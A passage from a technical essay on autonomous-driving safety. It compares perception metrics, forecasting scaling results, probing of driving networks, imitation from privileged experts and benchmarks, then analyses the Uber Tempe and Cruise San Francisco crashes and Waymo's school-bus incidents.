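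PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x at time t + Δ | true objects) ‖ p(x at time t + Δ | detected objects) )

Here x is the car's own position and Δ ranges over the next few seconds. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and equals zero when they match. If the detector misses a car in a distant parking lot, the planner's distribution barely changes, so the error adds almost nothing to the score.

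Philion and colleagues checked this by deleting five vehicles from each scene. The nuScenes Detection Score stayed about the same whether the deleted vehicles were near or far, while PKL penalized deleting near ones more. They also showed people pairs of flawed detections that the two metrics ranked differently by danger. In 79% of 730 responses, people's ranking matched PKL's, although some comments suggested that people had not fully understood the task.

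The raters judged how dangerous an error looked, whereas Schreier and colleagues measured what happened when the car drove. Their result is evidence against the planner-centric approach, but it is not decisive because they tested the displacement of PlanT's path, not PKL itself. Displacement is a flawed measure of safety because it treats half a meter toward a cyclist the same as half a meter away. It can also miss an error that has not yet changed the plan but soon will. Philion and colleagues did not want PKL to be the only measure of a detector, which is compatible with Schreier and colleagues' warning against relying on planner-centric measures alone.

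### Upgrades that make single decisions worse

A detector's averages can hide a lot of variation between individual moments. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector on low- and high-resolution versions of each camera frame and passed both outputs to the same planner or braking controller. They scored the two resulting decisions against the true scene. For the braking controller, the loss penalized braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing commands.

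Most upgrades did not change the braking loss. On 850 scenes from nuScenes, the higher resolution changed it in 2,893 of 34,149 frames. Of the upgrades that did change it, between 34% and 62% made it worse, depending on the dataset and the planner. In one frame, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the low-resolution detector had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the system misjudged its position from the image and placed it in the path, so the car braked hard unnecessarily.

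The average benefit varied just as widely. On KITTI, an older driving dataset, using the higher resolution on every frame removed about half of the braking loss, even though a third of the changes were harmful. On the 850 nuScenes scenes, it removed an estimated 1.1% of the loss, with a confidence interval from an 18% increase in loss to a 17% reduction. At higher resolution, the detector finds more real objects but also reports more false ones, and the controller reacts to both. In the smaller braking experiments, most of the harm was unnecessary braking, which is annoying and occasionally dangerous, but across all 850 scenes, about 60% of the harm was braking too weakly.

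Cong and Luong also found that the value of a detection depends heavily on which planner receives it. They ran two published planners on 1,440 recorded driving situations. The upgrade changed one planner's safety loss in 45 situations and the other's in only 5. This directly supports the concern about the 2023 study's use of a single planner.

None of this contradicts Good's theorem, because a measurement that is worth having on average can still mislead in a particular case. The tests also did not meet the theorem's condition that the agent make full use of its evidence. The high-resolution output replaced the low-resolution one, and the agent followed a fixed rule that treated the new output as true.

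The results are also consistent with a strong correlation across detectors. A better detector can perform clearly better over a whole drive, even if it does worse on many single frames, when the helpful changes are larger than the harmful ones. On KITTI, the total harm to braking was only 17% of the total benefit. A car can also probably recover from many bad decisions a moment later. Cong and Luong let 70 of their cases play out in a simulator for eight seconds. The direction of the effect agreed with the single-decision score in 57% of the cases, with a confidence interval from 41% to 73%, so it remains unclear whether the single-decision scores predict anything about crashes.

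### Waymo's forecasting models

A car's world model includes both the detector's estimate of the present and a forecast of what happens next. The robotaxi company Waymo has run the largest published experiment on forecasting. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025) describes 84 models trained on about 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of history and jointly predicted the movement of eight road users over the next eleven seconds. The models used positions, road shapes and traffic-light states already extracted by Waymo's perception software, so the quality of perception was the same for all of them.

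The models ranged from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, and their training compute varied by a factor of more than 100. Prediction error fell smoothly with more training compute, as it does for language models. The researchers then asked whether the models that predicted better also drove better.

To find out, they gave each model a short period of extra training, the same amount for all, in which it learned to plan for the Waymo car alone along a given route. They put the resulting policies into a closed-loop simulator for 30-second scenarios. Some of the other road users replayed recorded movements, while others were learned agents that could react to the car. Ten times a second, the policy generated 128 possible paths and chose one by this formula:

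y* = argminᵢ [ (1/R) Σⱼ ADE(yᵢ, yⱼ) − α ( Progress(yᵢ) − average progress ) ]

R is the number of paths, here 128, and ADE is the average distance between two of them. The first term favors a path close to the others, which is roughly the model's most typical prediction of what a human driver would do. The second favors paths that get further along the route than average, and α sets how strongly.

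In a made-up example, one path lies 2 meters from the others on average and makes 3 meters less progress than average, while a second lies 3 meters from the others and makes 5 meters more than average. The formula gives the first a score of 2 + 3α and the second 3 − 5α. The car takes the path with the lower score, which is the cautious first path when α = 0 and the faster second path once α passes 0.125.

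The researchers tuned α separately for each model so that all the policies were about equally assertive. They measured assertiveness as the ratio of scenarios in which a policy got much further than the human driver to scenarios in which it fell far behind, and adjusted α until this ratio was similar for every model. A policy that gets much further in 60 scenarios and falls far behind in 20 is as assertive by this measure as one with 30 and 10, but it fails to match the human driver's progress in twice as many scenarios.

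Retuning α keeps the balance between progress and caution roughly where it was. With fixed weights, an agent can use better information to go faster, as the crosswalk car did, and retuning limits this. The experiment therefore tests the effect of better forecasting with that balance held roughly constant. It doesn't show what would happen if engineers improved the forecasts and left α alone.

With assertiveness matched, the number of failed scenarios η fell as training compute C grew, roughly as

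η = a × C^(−b) + K

where a, b and K are positive constants fitted to the data. Under such a power law, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the avoidable failures by the same fraction, and K is the number that remains however large the model becomes. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of compute is too small to establish that the relationship really is a power law. The downward trend itself is clearer.

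A scenario counts as a failure if the policy causes a collision, or if it makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did. Waiting too long at an empty intersection counts as a failure, as does hitting a cyclist. The total combines all three types, so failures can drop without an equal drop in collisions.

This experiment also can't fully separate better forecasting from better decision-making. The selection formula contains no penalty for a collision. The policies avoid collisions because they learned from careful human drivers, whose likely next moves seldom involve hitting anything. A larger model that better predicts what a human driver would do is therefore also better at imitating one. Some of the improvement probably came from better forecasts of other road users, but some must have come from copying good decisions more faithfully.

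Even the link between prediction error and driving performance is weaker in other studies. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between displacement error and Driving Score across methods. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found an even worse match than earlier researchers had reported. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that comparisons between different models also reflect differences in architecture, size and training objective, whereas they kept one simple design and changed only its scale.

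### What driving networks predict before a crash

If better prediction makes these networks safer, we should find predictions inside them and see their plans change when the predictions do. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues looked for both in three networks trained on Waymo's public driving data. The first learned by copying recorded human actions (behavior cloning), and the second by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). The third, SMART, predicts the movements of many vehicles at once.

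Their main tool was the linear probe, a simple test of what information a network's internal activity contains. The researchers left the trained network unchanged and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a scene. They then trained a small separate classifier, which could only take weighted sums of these numbers, to predict which of 64 squares around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. If the classifier does well, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. The researchers also trained a probe on the network's raw input and subtracted its score to see how much the network itself had added.

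They trained the first two networks on increasing numbers of scenes and tested them on new ones. The table shows the share of tests with a vehicle collision and the probe's advantage over the raw input at one second ahead. The advantage is the difference in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

| Training scenes | Behavior cloning: collisions | Behavior cloning: probe advantage | Reinforcement learning: collisions | Reinforcement learning: probe advantage |
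|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3% | 0.020 | 9.1% | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 0.047 | 6.0% | 0.073 |
| 5,000 | 7.3% | 0.061 | 4.0% | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 0.070 | 2.3% | 0.056 |

In the behavior-cloning network, collisions fell as the probe's advantage grew, as one would expect if better prediction made it safer. The reinforcement-learning network followed that pattern only up to 1,000 scenes. After that, its collision rate fell by more than half, while the probe's advantage shrank for predictions one second ahead and disappeared for predictions four seconds ahead. Part of the drop at one second probably reflects a stronger baseline, since the probe on the network's own activations stayed about as accurate as before. Still, something other than easily readable forecasts of other vehicles seems to have produced the later safety gains.

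The forecasts were also poor in absolute terms. For the behavior-cloning network, the probe's F1 score for other vehicles stayed below 0.10, while a similar probe for the car's own future position scored above 0.50. When Jeon and colleagues removed the other vehicles, which should have made driving easier, both networks left the road more often. The researchers suspect that the networks had come to rely partly on the mere presence of traffic, because the training data contain few empty roads. More training data reduced the problem.

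The researchers then compared the probe's signal in the seconds before collisions with its average over whole drives, for each square around the car. In the behavior-cloning network, the signal was weak and scattered at four, three and two seconds before impact, and became concentrated near the car only in the last second (ten time steps). The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern, though there were far fewer collisions to study. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the networks register the other vehicle, but too late to avoid it.

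This fits the view that crashes come from poor world modeling, but the analysis covers only encounters that ended in a collision. It would support this view if networks usually avoid a crash when they register the danger early, so that most of the remaining crashes are ones in which they registered it late. But the signal might appear just as late in encounters that ended safely. Distinguishing these possibilities would take a comparison with near misses rather than with the average over whole drives.

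The interventions are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the network's predictions. A probe gives a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to "this vehicle will be in that square". The researchers added a multiple of that direction to the activations for one vehicle, which in effect changed the network's forecast for it. They then used another probe to check whether the car's own planned path had changed.

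In some cases they moved another vehicle's predicted position into the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one to see whether the plan improved.

| Network | Plan avoided an invented conflict | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
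| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

In all three networks, the plan responded appropriately in a little over 60% of cases. This is good evidence that predictions about other vehicles influence the plan. UniAD shows that researchers can't take that influence for granted in an end-to-end network. But most of the 181 cases involved an invented danger. Only 34 tested whether correcting a mistake leads to a better plan, and it did in 20 of them.

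The effect also depended on how the plan had to change. The behavior-cloning network changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases that required it, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 that called for more speed. A network that responds more readily to new dangers than to their absence errs toward caution, but it also benefits less from corrections showing that the road is clear.

A probe decoded all of these plans from the network's activations. The researchers did not let the cars drive on after an intervention and count collisions, so the experiment shows a link from prediction to plan but not from plan to harm. The link from prediction to plan is also inconsistent. Some plans stayed close to the correct path even though the predictions about surrounding vehicles were wrong. In two of SMART's failures, the car's own plan had been staying on course but turned the wrong way when Jeon and colleagues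 corrected the forecast for another vehicle.

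## End-to-end driving systems trained by imitation

An end-to-end driving network learns perception and control together by imitating demonstrations, so a bad decision can come from a poor representation of the scene or from a bad demonstration. The network has no separate detector that engineers can replace with a better one.

### Copying an expert that sees everything

Researchers who work in simulators often train such networks in two stages, a method they call "learning by cheating". They first build an expert, a program that drives using the exact position and speed of every road user, read directly from the simulator. They record the expert's actions along with the car's camera and LiDAR data, then train a second network, the student, to reproduce the expert's path and speed from the sensor data alone. Closeness to the expert is a proxy objective that does not penalize collisions, and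 it works only if the expert's actions would also be good for the student.

At first, better experts produced better students, but the students then stopped improving at a level well below their experts. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this gap to the expert's privileged information and describes three mismatches, in visibility, uncertainty and intent.

The visibility mismatch arises because the expert reacts to road users that the student's sensors can't pick up. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student gets a recording in which the car brakes for no visible reason. The mismatch may be worse when nobody is behind the van. A careful human would still slow down in case someone was there, but the expert has the position of every road user, so it drives past at full speed, and the student never gets an example of slowing down as a precaution.

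The uncertainty mismatch can leave the student with too small a safety margin. The expert has exact figures for other vehicles' speed and acceleration, so it can safely pass very close to them. Suppose it turns across traffic whenever it will clear the oncoming car by at least half a second. It never crashes, because it calculates the gap exactly. A student copies this rule perfectly, but its estimates of the gap have a standard deviation of half a second. When it estimates a gap of exactly half a second, it has about a 16% chance of crashing. Waiting for an estimated gap of 1.5 seconds would cut that to about 0.1%, but the expert never demonstrates this, because it would gain no safety from the delay. The best action depends on the driver's information, so an action that is right for the expert can be wrong for a student that knows less.

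The intent mismatch is that the expert navigates by a detailed route, while the student gets only a single target point somewhere ahead. When that point lay in the next lane, the student steered aggressively toward it and ignored the traffic in between. It did so even in clear weather on open roads with little traffic, where perception should have been easy.

### Limiting what the expert can see

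Nguyen and colleagues modified PDM-Lite, a widely used rule-based expert, to reduce the first two mismatches, and named the new version LEAD. LEAD ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, and accounts for darkness and bad weather when judging what is visible. It brakes when a visible hazard is close, even if the exact forecast shows no collision. It also slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming cars as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

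The researchers then trained the same student network on the same amount of driving from each expert. They tested the students in CARLA on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 meters, each with one dangerous situation. The first two rows of the table show this comparison, and the rest show two later changes to the student. Each figure is a Driving Score averaged over three training runs.

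| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Student of the original expert | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| Student of the restricted expert | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| Also with a simpler path-planning stage | 40.70 | 87.26 |
| Also with three route points instead of one | 42.13 | 89.29 |

Restricting the expert raised the student's score by half on the long routes and by a little over one point on the short ones. Long routes give the student more chances to make mistakes, and the penalties are multiplied together. The expert's score barely changed, at 73 on Longest6 v2 with or without the restriction and 97.0 against 96.8 on Bench2Drive. On Longest6 v2, the restricted expert completed 93% of the route distance, down from 100%. Since its score stayed the same, it must have incurred fewer penalties, perhaps partly because it drove a shorter distance.

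Besides the gains in progress, Nguyen and colleagues found that infractions per 100 km generally fell with each change. The exception was leaving the route, which became more common once the student stopped steering so strongly toward the target point.

The student's sensors and architecture stayed the same in the first comparison, so the improvement came from the demonstrations. This supports the view that what a system learns to do matters separately from what it can sense. But the student's world model may also have changed, because demonstrations shape what an end-to-end network learns to detect. A student that no longer has to copy reactions to pedestrians it can't see may learn to represent the visible ones more accurately.

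The two later changes improved how the student uses route information. The first removed a small stage near the end of the network that gave the target point too much influence over the path. The second added the previous and next route points. Together they account for about 8 points on Longest6 v2 and 4 on Bench2Drive, and these gains should not count as effects of the restricted expert.

Better sensing helped too. In a later version trained on more data, Nguyen and colleagues kept the network the same and varied the sensors. The network scored 43 on Longest6 v2 with cameras alone, 52 with either LiDAR or radar added, and 54 with both. On Bench2Drive, adding LiDAR raised the share of routes completed without any infraction from 79.5% to 85.6%, which cut failures by 30%. A wider view seems to have mattered less. With both LiDAR and radar, a network with 140° camera coverage scored 57 on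 Longest6 v2 and one with 360° coverage scored 54, a difference within the variation between runs.

On the long routes, better demonstrations and better sensors each added roughly 10 points. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different versions of the network and different amounts of data.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that their method required hand tuning and that they tested it only with a rule-based expert in a simulator. Human drivers can't see through vans either, so the visibility mismatch is probably smaller when a network learns from recordings of people. Even in simulation, the improved student still scored far below PDM-Lite, with a Driving Score of 3.5 compared with 36.3 on routes averaging 12 km in a town absent from the student's training data.

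### Replacing the planning stage

Another way to separate world modeling from decision-making is to keep a network's perception stages and replace its planner. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) does this with three networks. The new planner, CLAP-AD, still learns its path by imitation, but it scores a range of possible speeds instead of copying the expert's. It checks whether, at each speed, the car would keep its distance from others, could stop for red lights, and could stop for stop signs. The car then chooses among the speeds that pass all three tests, and brakes if none do.

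On Bench2Drive, the new planner raised UniAD's Driving Score from 45.8 to 74.3 and that of VAD, a similar network, from 42.4 to 75.0. The design of both networks' perception stages stayed the same, and these large gains fit the earlier evidence that UniAD's planner made little use of what the network perceived. In a smaller test on ten routes, the new speed objective alone lowered the score of UniAD's original planner from 45.1 to 40.5. The same objective with the new planner scored 59.4, and further tuning raised that to about 75.

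The third network was a version of Nguyen and colleagues' student, and its score fell from 94.7 to 92.3. CLAP-AD attributes the difference to the experts the networks learned from. UniAD and VAD learned from Think2Drive, an expert trained by reinforcement learning that chose noticeably different speeds when it repeated the same scenario. The third network learned from a rule-based expert that drove the scenario identically each time. Imitation works well when the expert is consistent, so the new objective had less to fix.

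### Accuracy on recorded data

A student's error on recorded drives measures how well it predicts the expert's actions, but students with similar errors can drive very differently. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) tested 45 networks that steered a simulated car while the expert's program controlled its speed. Among the half with the lowest errors, the correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. Of two networks with similar errors, one completed most of its trips, while the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

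This is probably because an expert rarely leaves its lane, so its recordings contain few examples of how to return to it. When the researchers added test images from cameras pointing left and right, which resemble the view from a car that has gone off course, the correlation rose to 0.77.

Similar problems later appeared with real recordings. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports that the method that came first on recorded data in the 2023 nuPlan driving competition did poorly in closed-loop tests. Another group found that a simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration could match the best systems on nuScenes. About three quarters of nuScenes is simple straight driving, according to *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). AD-MLP, another network that bypasses perception, had a Driving Score of 18 on Bench2Drive and completed no routes successfully.

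Waymo found a closer link among forecasting models of a single design, with simulated failures falling as prediction error fell. But the link doesn't always hold, even within one design. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained one design on up to 4 million recorded demonstrations. The distance between its planned path and the human driver's fell by about 12% with each doubling of the data. Its closed-loop safety score rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The researchers suspect that by then the remaining errors made little difference in most situations, and that adding examples of rare situations would help more than adding data in general.

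### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings, tries to make open-loop tests more informative by scoring the consequences of a plan. It simulates the car following its plan for four seconds while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

NC covers collisions, DAC covers whether the car stays on the drivable surface, and TTC covers whether it always keeps a safe time margin before a potential collision. EP measures progress and C measures comfort. A plan that causes a collision loses half or all of its score, however much progress it makes.

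*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* collected published results for systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. It also compared Driving Score with an older metric, displacement error, which is the distance between the planned and recorded paths. It measured agreement using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the systems in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed.

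| Measure on recorded data | Number of systems | Rank correlation with Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | 7 | −0.36 |
| Overall NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable surface | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions | 8 | 0.45 |

If displacement error were a useful measure, its correlation with Driving Score would be near −1, because lower error should go with a higher score. The study reports −0.36, which is not distinguishable from zero with only seven systems. The ranks in its table give an even weaker correlation of about −0.14. The overall NAVSIM score predicts Driving Score much better.

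Seven of the eight systems scored between 97.8 and 98.6 on the collision term, which leaves little difference to rank them by. The eighth, SafeDrive, scored 99.5 and accounts for much of the weak correlation, which would be about 0.67 without it. With so few systems, the difference between 0.45 and 0.83 could also be chance. The low figure for the collision term therefore doesn't mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

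### Why SafeDrive fell in the ranking

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) improved the world model in their driving system, *SafeDrive*, specifically to make the system safer. It considers 128 possible paths and predicts how nearby road users would move in each case. It then estimates the chance of colliding with each road user at each moment and favors paths on which all these chances are low. SafeDrive caused 61 collisions in 12,146 NAVSIM scenes and had the best scores of the eight systems compared for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface and time to collision.

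SafeDrive's overall NAVSIM score ranked third, but its Driving Score of 66.8 on Bench2Drive ranked fifth. Hydra-NeXt (73.9) and VADv2 (76.2) scored higher on Bench2Drive despite worse results on all three safety terms. The researchers who compared the benchmarks attribute this to SafeDrive's caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly and running out of time. Each such penalty takes 30% off the score for a route.

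This explanation is plausible but shaky. The same study states that these results follow Bench2Drive's scoring rules, and *SimLingo* (2025) notes that those rules ignore the penalty for low speed. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than the two systems that overtook it. But Kim and colleagues describe the score as including the low-speed penalty. They don't report the car's speed or its infractions by type on Bench2Drive, so slowness, unfinished routes and collisions all remain possible causes.

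Slow driving can lower the score even without a speed penalty, because a car that stalls or crawls leaves routes unfinished. Scores also depend on the rules. Hydra-NeXt scored 65.9 under rules that penalize low speed and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's rules, which have no such penalty and allow more time.

A low Driving Score does not necessarily mean unsafe driving. CLAP-AD shows the trade-off between safety and progress more clearly. In the harder stage of a newer version of NAVSIM, it raised a network's collision-avoidance score from 79.9 to 90.3, while the network's progress score fell from 89.6 to 78.8. A measure that gave enough weight to progress would have ranked the safer version lower. But caution doesn't always lower the overall score. In a related test, SparseDriveV2 had the highest Driving Score of nine systems, 94.6, although it was the slowest relative to traffic.

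### Comparing modular and end-to-end systems

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) points to a lack of standardized benchmarks and of thorough comparisons between modular and end-to-end systems. Such comparisons might show whether explicit world modeling makes a car safer. The closest substitutes use a rule-based planner that receives the true state of the scene, as if a modular system had perfect perception.

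These tests give conflicting results. In CARLA, PDM-Lite scores 73 on Longest6 v2, while the best student of the LEAD expert scores 62. On NAVSIM, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed gets the true scene as input, but it scores 94.6 for avoiding collisions in Guo and colleagues' comparison. All the end-to-end networks score at least 97.2, including several that use only cameras. Perfect information about the present didn't make PDM-Closed the safest, but the planner also makes more progress than any of the networks, so it may simply drive more assertively. Neither test shows how a modular system would do on a real road, where no detector supplies the true state.

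Another problem with comparing deployable systems is that they seldom differ in only one respect. Many older networks on Bench2Drive learned from demonstrations by Think2Drive, while several recent ones learned from PDM-Lite, which *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* describes as significantly stronger. The systems also differ in their sensors (some use LiDAR, others only cameras) and their objectives (some copy an expert, others score possible plans for safety). In the experiments above, changes to the demonstrations, the sensors and the planner each shifted some Driving Scores by about 10 points or more, which is enough to hide a difference between modular and end-to-end design or create a false one.

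Experiments that vary one part at a time avoid much of this confusion. Kim and colleagues tested all four combinations of two perception networks and two planners on NAVSIM. Switching to the stronger perception network raised the overall score by 0.3 points with the DiffusionDrive planner and by 2.0 points with the SafeDrive planner. They conclude that SafeDrive's planner uses the perception network's output, while DiffusionDrive's plans hardly depend on it. But the collision term rose by about the same amount with both planners, 0.4 and 0.5 points. Most of the difference between the overall gains came from staying on the drivable surface. A fair test of modular against end-to-end driving would need a similar design, using the same sensors and training data for both and reporting collisions separately from progress.

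## Crashes and traffic violations by self-driving cars

Researchers can rerun a simulated drive with a better detector, but a real crash happens only once, so investigators have to work out from the logs what might have prevented it. To help separate world modeling from decision-making, they can ask whether perfect perception alone would have prevented the harm, and whether a different decision rule would have prevented it with the perception the car had. The answer to both can be yes, because a crash often takes several failures at once.

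### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car with a human operator at the wheel killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. In its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The car was traveling at about 71 km/h (44 mph).

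| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the left lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
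| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors first detected her from about 107 meters away and tracked her until the crash, but the software never identified her as a person crossing the road. It predicted an object's path from the object's recent positions and a typical goal for objects of its type. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It couldn't calculate her speed from a single position, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to record several new positions, it predicted that she would follow the lane.

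Uber had also not programmed the software to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from crosswalks. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case. The omission is hard to excuse because Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, their operators sometimes met people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained the operators to deal with them.

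Perfect perception alone would probably have saved her. With a steady, correct classification, even the old software could have predicted her path from her movement. The car was 74 meters away when she had just entered the lane next to its own. Stopping in that distance requires braking at about 2.7 m/s², well within the limits of Uber's ordinary braking.

A different decision rule could also have saved her. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a very rapid increase in braking. It then did not brake for one second, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. After that, it braked hard only if this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. In Tempe this one-second delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 63 km/h (39 mph).

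Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 meters from her when the one-second wait began. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop in about 21 meters. If it had braked fully at once, it would have avoided her or, allowing for a short delay in the brakes, hit her much more slowly. Removing only the one-second wait would have helped far less, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and the car would still have hit her at around 50 km/h.

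The car could have stopped without emergency braking if the software had slowed for any object in the road that it could not identify consistently. By 2.6 seconds before impact, the software had changed its classification several times, and braking from then at about 4 m/s² would have stopped the car in time.

Under such a rule, the car also slows unnecessarily for many harmless objects. Uber introduced the one-second wait because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The car's weak perception was therefore part of the reason for its weak braking rule.

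The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the crash, but Uber had disabled it while its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. These simulations don't isolate the effect of the decision rule, because Volvo's system used its own sensors as well as its own braking rule.

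The operator was the last safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier and rarely checked the video of the remaining operators.

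Better automation can weaken this safeguard. The NTSB points to research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail, a change in attention that resembles risk compensation. If better perception halves the number of failures but the operator catches a smaller share of those that remain, it could prevent fewer than half of the crashes.

### San Francisco, October 2023

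On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then moved off with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical causes. Koopman (2024) combined the reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and was more critical of the car's design than the reports were.

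The first impact and the dragging had different causes. The pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk against the signal 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car correctly predicted that she would clear its lane in time, and it sped up by about 13 km/h (8 mph) while she was crossing that lane. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way and a Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h.

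Until then, the Cruise car had detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan accurately. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths it predicted for the two were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either path would cross the Cruise car's. It did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her, or for where she might end up if it did.

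The woman landed in the self-driving car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only if it had sent a braking command by the moment she landed. It sent the command about half a second later, when it was tracking her only intermittently, because it detected that something occupied the road ahead. Perfect perception could have prevented the impact only if the car had also reacted the instant she landed or predicted where she would fall.

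Exponent concludes that the impact may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Koopman replies that the car had plenty of warning, because a pedestrian stranded in traffic one lane away is a reason to slow down. California law also requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care, by slowing down or otherwise protecting the pedestrian. Koopman has the stronger case on whether a different decision rule would have helped. The car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, so it could have followed a rule to slow down near her without better perception, and slowing down would have given it more time to stop.

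The car dragged the woman because its software was wrong about two things, including where the car had hit her. After a collision, the software worked out which side of the car had been hit from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The woman was so close to the front that the car's body hid most of her from its LiDAR, which detected only a raised leg pointing toward the next lane. The software therefore misclassified the impact as a side collision.

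Cruise's rules called for an emergency stop after a frontal collision of this kind, but after a side collision the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a labeling error in its map caused the software to determine that it had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started moving again.

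The car dragged the woman for about 6 meters at up to 12 km/h. Her legs were visible in a side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify them. The car stopped only because her body had made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a vehicle fault. Quinn Emanuel reports that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 meters.

If the car had perceived the impact correctly, it would have made an emergency stop. With a correct map, it would probably have stayed still even if it had still misjudged which side was hit. A better rule would also have prevented the dragging. When choosing how to respond to a collision, Cruise's software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a possible person, so it could have kept the car still after any such collision until a human had looked at the scene. Koopman argues that the car should have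 needed at least a remote worker's approval to move. The remote staff connected within about five seconds, when the car was already pulling over.

Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the company's description, quoted by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, the car could pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. The original rule to pull over also had a safety purpose, since a car that stops in traffic creates a hazard and can block emergency vehicles. San Francisco had complained that Cruise's cars did this. The rule worked when the software assessed the collision correctly, but it made no allowance for errors in that assessment.

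### Waymo cars and school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, school officials in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's robotaxis were driving past such buses. According to Good Morning America, there had been at least 19 cases since August, with no reported injuries.

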